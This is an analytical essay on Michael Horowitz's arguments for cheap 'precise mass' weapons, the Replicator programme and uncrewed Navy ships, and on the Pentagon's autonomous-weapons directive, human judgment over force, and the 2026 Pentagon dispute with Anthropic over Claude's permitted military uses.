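The Pentagon's main attempt to buy precise mass began while Horowitz worked there. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator on 28 August 2023. Its goal was to field "multiple thousands" of attritable (cheap enough to lose) autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. In *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history, Hicks and Sherman (2026) write that Horowitz's advice on whether this was technically feasible was "especially influential" and that he had advocated such a change for a decade. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the 2016 essay.

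Judging by public information, the programme missed its deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) cites a former defense official who said that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of systems by summer 2025. Several current and former officials gave DefenseScoop (2025), a defence technology news site, a similar figure. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). Hicks and Sherman reply that thousands more were on contract by June 2025 and that the Pentagon may have reached the goal since. The Pentagon has moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command.

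Money was part of the problem. Replicator's first phase cost about $1 billion over two years, and Congress passed the 2024 budget six months late. Horowitz told the Council that he had argued for ten times the funding, and that a large spending law in July 2025 had provided this "in some ways". But more money might not have been enough. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, warned Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's buying system couldn't meet Replicator's timetable except in very limited circumstances. Horowitz's own theory emphasises organisational obstacles of this kind, so one might have expected him to weigh this one heavily when he judged what was feasible.

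Replicator is mostly evidence about how fast the Pentagon can buy weapons, rather than whether those weapons would work against China. The Congressional Research Service lists their range as an open question.

### Robot ships for the Navy

Horowitz (2026) makes his most detailed proposal in *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There*. The Navy had 291 ships in early May 2026, well short of the 355 that Congress called for in a 2017 law, and large American shipyards are years behind schedule. He wants smaller yards, including ones that build yachts, to make "medium autonomous warships" that sail with no crew.

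Horowitz's model is the Defiant, a 180-foot test ship that costs about $25 million without weapons or mission systems. It could carry eight missiles, and a larger design called the Dauntless could carry 16. The first ship in an earlier programme for bigger robot ships reached $500 million, largely because the Navy wanted room for an optional crew, who would need beds, kitchens and heating. The new ships would work alongside a cruiser, which would use them as extra magazines and sensors. Horowitz also wants small explosive boats for "Hellscape", a plan by the US command in the Pacific to fill the waters around Taiwan with uncrewed weapons.

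Sixteen missiles at $2 million each would cost $32 million, more than a bare Defiant, so the plan also needs cheaper missiles. Horowitz cites a Navy plan to spend $1.6 billion on about 4,500 of them by 2031, or roughly $356,000 each. He also cites the 2027 budget request, which is $156 million for 353, or about $442,000 each. That is about a quarter more than the Navy plan's average and above the "under $400,000" price he gives. Early batches of a weapon usually cost more than later ones, so the plan could still come in on budget, but only if the price falls as production grows.

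The Navy has since moved in the direction he wanted. It had already asked industry for designs when the essay came out, and nine days later it named seven companies to compete (Barrett 2026, *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing*). Two companies it left out sued the Navy in July (Ceder 2026, *2 defense tech companies sue US Navy*). On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 ships at around $40 million each (Ceder 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*). The builders are Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic (Naval Today 2026, *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels*).

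HII, the country's largest military shipbuilder, will build ten of the ships, according to Seapower Magazine's *HII Wins U.S. Navy Contract for 10 ROMULUS USVs* (2026), so not all the work is going to yacht yards and newcomers. The $40 million may cover equipment that the Defiant's $25 million leaves out. Horowitz thinks the Navy should count these ships as warships once they can launch weapons or conduct surveillance, but counting all 30 would only increase a fleet of 291 to 321. Trevithick notes in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships* (2026) that the Navy has persistently struggled to field such vessels.

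### Evidence from the war with Iran

Horowitz wrote the Navy essay during the war with Iran and draws two kinds of evidence from that war. The better evidence concerns stockpiles. The Navy had used several years' worth of Tomahawk cruise missiles in a short time against an enemy much weaker than China. This supports buying missiles that factories can replace quickly, regardless of one's view of drones.

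He also points to LUCAS, an American copy of the Shahed drone that US forces first used in the war. He calls it the country's first precise mass system, and the admiral in charge of American forces in the region called it indispensable. That is encouraging, but the essay doesn't say how many the military fired or how many hit.

The United Arab Emirates detected 941 Iranian drones, and 65 got through to strike targets such as ports, airports and data centres, according to *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East*. That is about 7 percent, below the range that Horowitz and Schwartz had called sustainable. At $35,000 a drone, each hit would have cost Iran around $500,000, still far less than an expensive cruise missile.

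Horowitz calls the fighting in the Gulf and Red Sea "a direct rehearsal" for the Pacific. This seems too strong, because the Gulf is narrow and Iran can launch from its own coast, while the United States would have to fight for Taiwan from bases much further away.

### Are drones a new kind of weapon?

Some sceptics think the excitement about drones is misplaced because they do old jobs at a lower price. *Generating Effects*, a Substack essay, compares each type of drone with an older weapon. A small drone that attacks soldiers near the front does the work of mortars. A Shahed does the work of a cruise missile but carries a smaller warhead, and an interceptor drone is a cheaper, less capable alternative to an air-defence missile. Buying any of them takes money from something else, such as factories for better missiles, so the right choice depends on the war a country expects to fight.

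Horowitz can agree with nearly all of this. He told the Council that he doesn't love the word "revolutionary", and his case rests on price. A cheap cruise missile may do the same job as an American one, but it matters a great deal that the Houthis can afford it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) goes further, arguing that affordable precise mass and other changes in Ukraine do amount to a revolution in military affairs.

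In the War on the Rocks article *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) attribute the success of drones to bad armies. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because Rome's disciplined infantry had disappeared. Russia couldn't coordinate its tanks, infantry and aircraft in 2022, so the front stopped moving, and drones are deadliest against troops who stay put. An army that could move fast and control the air would drive off the drone operators. The article reverses the position Salinas and LeVay took a year earlier.

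Davis's account suggests that drones may instead be keeping the front static, because troops have to gather to take ground, and gathering within range of thousands of cheap drones gets them killed. The timing supports Salinas and LeVay's account of how the stalemate began. According to Bronk, large-scale manoeuvre had stopped by mid-2023, after both sides had lost many of their best units, and drones came to dominate the front only by 2024. This timing doesn't show whether a better army could get moving again now. Salinas and LeVay concede that nobody has yet seen two large forces with drones meet before either has dug in.

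### The width of the Pacific

Bronk makes the objection that matters most for Horowitz's advice, since Horowitz mainly wants these weapons for a war with China. The small drones that dominate in Ukraine fly about 15 miles at most, but the US Air Force and Navy would be fighting across thousands of miles of ocean. Bronk accepts that Taiwan could use huge numbers of them on its beaches, but says they couldn't stop Chinese missiles or high-flying aircraft. Drones with enough range would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and uncrewed jets tens of millions. Bronk wants the United States to put most of its effort into crewed aircraft, large warships and advanced missiles, as China does even though it has the world's largest drone industry.

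Even the Shahed's range of about 2,000 kilometres is less than the distance from Guam to Taiwan. Horowitz's Navy proposal partly addresses this problem, since ships could bring the weapons closer. The missiles he recommends cost about what Bronk says a useful long-range weapon must cost. The two agree that the United States has too few missiles and needs submarines, but they disagree about how to spend additional money. Bronk is probably right that much of what works in Ukraine would be little use to American forces in the opening weeks of a Pacific war. That is a stronger argument against buying millions of quadcopters than against buying $400,000 cruise missiles.

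### Would anyone fear a ship with no crew?

A robot ship might not impress allies or enemies as much as one with sailors aboard. Horowitz answers that the Navy already has too few working ships to be everywhere it should be, and that new shipyards would take a decade or more. He also thinks that a ship that would be useless in a war with China won't deter China, and that it is wrong to put sailors on vulnerable ships as a tripwire. This last reply needs more argument, because he doesn't discuss the possibility that an enemy who would expect a war after killing American sailors may hope to get away with sinking an empty ship. In the Council interview, he conceded that a "mini destroyer" might deter nobody at first, but he expected this to change once people saw what it could do.

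Horowitz concedes more on reliability. The Navy's earlier experiments showed that it still has to prove such ships can cope with jamming, GPS loss and cyber attacks. Bronk reports that many Western-made drones failed in Ukraine because of electronic warfare and harsh conditions. Horowitz replies that autonomy has improved a lot in ten years and that keeping the present shipbuilding system is the bigger risk. He would deploy the ships in safer waters first, then in more dangerous ones as they proved reliable. This is sensible but takes time, and he also warns that the Navy could struggle to deter China by 2027.

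## What rules does Horowitz favour for autonomous weapons and military AI?

Horowitz defends a US policy that bans no type of autonomous weapon and doesn't require a person to approve each shot. He wants the military to test these weapons properly, and he wants a person to make an informed decision to use force and answer for the result. He accepts a stricter rule for nuclear weapons. He favours modest agreements between rival countries to make accidents less dangerous.

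Horowitz has long worried that people overlook how much existing weapons already do by themselves. In their 2014 article on smart weapons and "killer robots", he and Scharre discussed how guided munitions had reduced civilian suffering. If they were right, a carelessly worded ban could push armies back to less accurate weapons. Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09 in 2012, according to the introduction to his annotated copy of the later version (Scharre 2023).

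### What the directive requires

Horowitz's office rewrote the directive in 2023 partly because the Pentagon has to cancel, extend or revise its directives every ten years. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, adds that people had badly misread the original. Campaigners seemed to think the Pentagon was secretly stockpiling autonomous weapons, while many officials thought the policy prohibited them. AI had also improved, and the war in Ukraine had shown how easily jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot.

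The changes to the directive were modest. Its core stayed the same, according to the official news report *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). Horowitz said at the time that one aim was to clarify the language (Breaking Defense, *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*, 2023).

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the text of the revised directive, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must leave the people in charge of it room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It is more specific about what testing and training must show:

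- The weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it.
- It completes an attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it stops or asks the operator for more input.
- It is robust enough to keep failures, and the harm they do, to an acceptable level. The directive says this doesn't mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing.
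- Trained operators can understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and turn its functions on and off.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials at two stages: after research and prototyping but before formal development, and again before the military puts the weapon into operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first and its acquisition chief for the second. In each review, the officials check seven points, including human judgment, safety, testing and legality. Requests go to the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, the post Horowitz held when the directive came out.

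If the military substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or mission, it needs both approvals again. In an urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the reviews. Four groups of weapons don't need them at all:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, as long as the military doesn't intend to use them in an autonomous mode.
- Supervised defences that protect bases or crewed vehicles and ships from sudden or overwhelming attack, if they fire at objects and not at people.
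- Supervised defences that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships on operations, again only against objects.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming.

Cyber weapons and mines fall outside the directive entirely. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems.

The first exemption depends heavily on what the military intends. A missile that locks on to a target after launch can count as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics meant to ensure that the seeker finds only the target they chose. That target must be a particular tank or formation, not just any tank of a given model. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

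### Three myths

Horowitz wrote the 2025 essay because he thought mistaken beliefs about the directive were discouraging the services from building weapons that it allows. The directive doesn't ban any autonomous weapons, contrary to one of these beliefs, although a weapon that nobody could use lawfully would fail the legal review, whether or not it was autonomous. It also doesn't limit research, prototyping or experiments, as another myth holds, since the first senior review comes after all of these.

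The myth that bothers Horowitz most is that the directive requires a human in the loop. The directive doesn't use that phrase, and he says the omission was intentional. He reads "appropriate human judgment" as an informed human decision before the use of force. "In the loop" suggests that someone supervises the weapon throughout an attack, but nobody does that even for many ordinary guided missiles. The essay doesn't seem to have settled the matter inside the Pentagon. In June 2026, a defense official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop."

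### Where the human decides

Horowitz explains his standard with four weapons, starting with the Phalanx gun. A commander authorises its use to protect the ship. When more missiles arrive than a person can handle, an operator switches the gun to automatic mode, and it selects targets and fires at them itself. Both people have exercised judgment, although neither approves each shot. The Phalanx doesn't need the two senior reviews because it is defensive.

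Next he imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where communications don't work. A commander has already authorised force, and an operator decides to launch. The missile then uses a computer vision algorithm to find and attack a target, and nobody can call it back. Horowitz says the difference from today's radar-guided missiles is that the seeker is smarter. This plays down an important change, because a pilot firing an AMRAAM chooses a particular aircraft, while a missile that searches for anything matching a type leaves that choice to the software. The directive's definitions distinguish between the two.

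His third case is a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside piloted ones. Under current plans, a human pilot oversees their use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that a commander could send to destroy enemy bombers. The aircraft would identify the bombers and fire at them without further human approval. The commander exercises human judgment in deciding to authorise the mission and is accountable for what follows.

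He is more cautious about an autonomous tank. Ground combat involves so many kinds of targets and situations that he expects such a tank to have a narrow mission and a lot of human oversight, unless AI improves greatly. He doesn't say exactly who would approve what, but presumably people would have to make decisions during the battle as well as before it. As a rule of thumb, he thinks autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. Software can learn to recognise a warship, but judging whether a particular person is a lawful target is much harder.

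### Is a decision before launch enough?

Human Rights Watch, the Red Cross and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots worry that approval before launch can be too far removed from the attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for enemy radars, and it finds one three hours later, just after a family has taken shelter beside it. Although the commander made an informed decision and the drone correctly identified the radar, nobody has judged whether the attack is acceptable with the family there.

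Many critics therefore prefer a standard of "meaningful human control". Forty-two states backed it in a joint statement in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Horowitz writes that the United States has consistently opposed the phrase because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. The wording may matter less than the dispute suggests, since The Cove quotes British policy as seeking meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which Horowitz could probably accept.

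Horowitz replied to the broader worry in an interview with Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot can already fire a missile at a radar without being able to stop it if the radar turns out to be on top of a school. Militaries have used such weapons since the 1980s, and he considers them far better than the area bombing of the Second World War. The law requires commanders to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. He doesn't find the ethical objections very persuasive if an autonomous weapon hits its intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old and a person remains accountable.

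This is a good reply to anyone who wants continuous human control of every weapon, but it leaves open how much time may pass between the decision and the attack. A missile might fly for minutes, while an aircraft could search for hours as civilians move below. The directive requires limits on time and area but sets no maximum. A critic could accept today's missiles and still ask for a new human decision after an hour, or whenever the situation on the ground changes.

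Accountability doesn't fully solve the problem either. It identifies who must answer for an attack but doesn't give that person a chance to prevent a mistake. If a well-tested weapon fails in a way nobody could have foreseen, it would be hard to blame the commander, or perhaps anyone else. Horowitz relies on testing to make such failures rare. He also argues that commanders have good reason to want reliable weapons, since their own lives depend on them. That incentive is weaker when a failure would endanger foreign civilians but not their own troops.

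Outsiders can't easily check how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the risks. It pointed out that, according to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review, and that in January 2023 a defense official wouldn't say whether any had. Horowitz describes the reviews as a simple checklist based on existing rules in order to reassure the services, but critics can cite the same description as evidence that the directive restrains the services very little.

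### Preventing accidents between rivals

Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them. He finds the wording awkward but thinks the weapons' destructive power arguably justifies it.

Confidence-building measures can help with nuclear risks that depend on what other countries do. They are less formal than arms control treaties and rely on the usual desire, even among enemies, to avoid a war that neither side intended. During the Cold War, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which used notifications and information sharing to stop either side from misreading the other's naval movements. Horowitz judges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the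 agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly".

Horowitz's frequent co-author Kahn makes the fullest case for such measures in War on the Rocks. *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022) proposes that the five major nuclear powers jointly promise to require final human confirmation for any nuclear launch and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms, such as drones. The proposal would still allow long-range missiles, because people decide when to launch them.

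Kahn's main example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who received a false alert of an American nuclear attack from a warning system in 1983 and reported it as an error. She fears that more automation could leave nobody in his position. By her account, even the Soviet "dead hand" system, Perimeter, left the final decision to junior officers.

She argues that countries would give up nothing by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, because they all do so already. This makes the promise easier to obtain, but it would change little unless a government was later tempted to automate and the promise held it back. Horowitz cautions that countries that fear losing their nuclear weapons in a first strike have the most reason to automate, and so may be the least willing to sign. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons, but the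 United States and China are not the most vulnerable nuclear powers.

For other weapons, Horowitz suggests an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the naval one. Countries would tell each other about autonomous systems they had deployed, so that a malfunction would be less likely to look like an attack. He admits that this would be hard, because nobody can tell from the outside how autonomous a drone is, and it is difficult to prove that a software failure was an accident. Information that reassures a rival might also help it build better weapons. His August 2021 essay with Potter and Foresman deals with an easier case, American leadership on space debris. Debris endangers everyone's satellites, including those of the country that caused it.

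The main agreement so far is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023. It isn't legally binding. Its signatories say they will review the legality of military AI, test it, train the people who use it, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Much of this resembles the directive, and Horowitz presents both as a model for other countries. His Pentagon office worked on international norms for military AI, but the declaration was the State Department's. Sixty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not, so for now it can do little to prevent accidents between the United States and its main rivals.

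The Trump administration appears less interested in such norms. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, doesn't mention the declaration, though this omission doesn't amount to withdrawing from it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon contract barred the military from using its AI model, Claude, for domestic mass surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions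 "unprecedented".

Horowitz told Schneider that Anthropic's position was reasonable but that he wished it hadn't said "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what the phrase means. He agreed with the company that large language models weren't ready to run such weapons, and doubted that one could pass the Pentagon's own reviews. As far as he knew, the Pentagon wasn't asking to use them that way, so he thought the fight was needless. He later asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

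Horowitz's account of the directive makes Anthropic's caution easier to understand. If no type of autonomous weapon is off limits, "all lawful purposes" could include autonomous weapons that run on Claude. The Pentagon may not have planned to build one, but a contract also covers uses it might want later. The reviews would be a real obstacle to such a weapon, though officials can waive them.

Horowitz was also fairly sympathetic to the idea that a company could stay out of autonomous weapons by offering its model only through the cloud. These weapons generally have to work without a data link, so their software must run on board. The distinction is useful in practice, but he overstates it by saying that a cloud-only system "almost by definition" can't power one. The directive's definition depends on whether an operator has to intervene, not on where the computer is. A drone with a working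 connection could receive targets from a remote model without anyone approving them.

### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required it to review the policy every year after that. In July, the Arms Control Association still listed January 2023 as the date of the last update. Readers who need the exact rules may want to check for a newer version.

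Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine veteran, objected to the speed. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or civilians. Allies might then restrict American use of their bases, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

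Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, and he wrote that an update made sense because the technology was changing so fast. He liked the memorandum's emphasis on human accountability, and thought the memorandum kept more of Biden's policy than its language suggested. But he questioned whether anyone would trust this White House to carry it out, and he wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. This is a significant concession, because his case for the directive assumes that officials will follow their own rules.

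The directive largely leaves out the AI risk that worries Horowitz most. He told Schneider that he was less concerned about a rogue drone swarm than about senior leaders who don't understand AI and trust its advice too much. The directive covers weapons but not the software that helps commanders choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. NOTUS reported that Claude helped the military orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first day of the war with Iran. Early in that war, the United States struck a girls' school by mistake, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. A Senate defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but like the directive, it doesn't define those levels.
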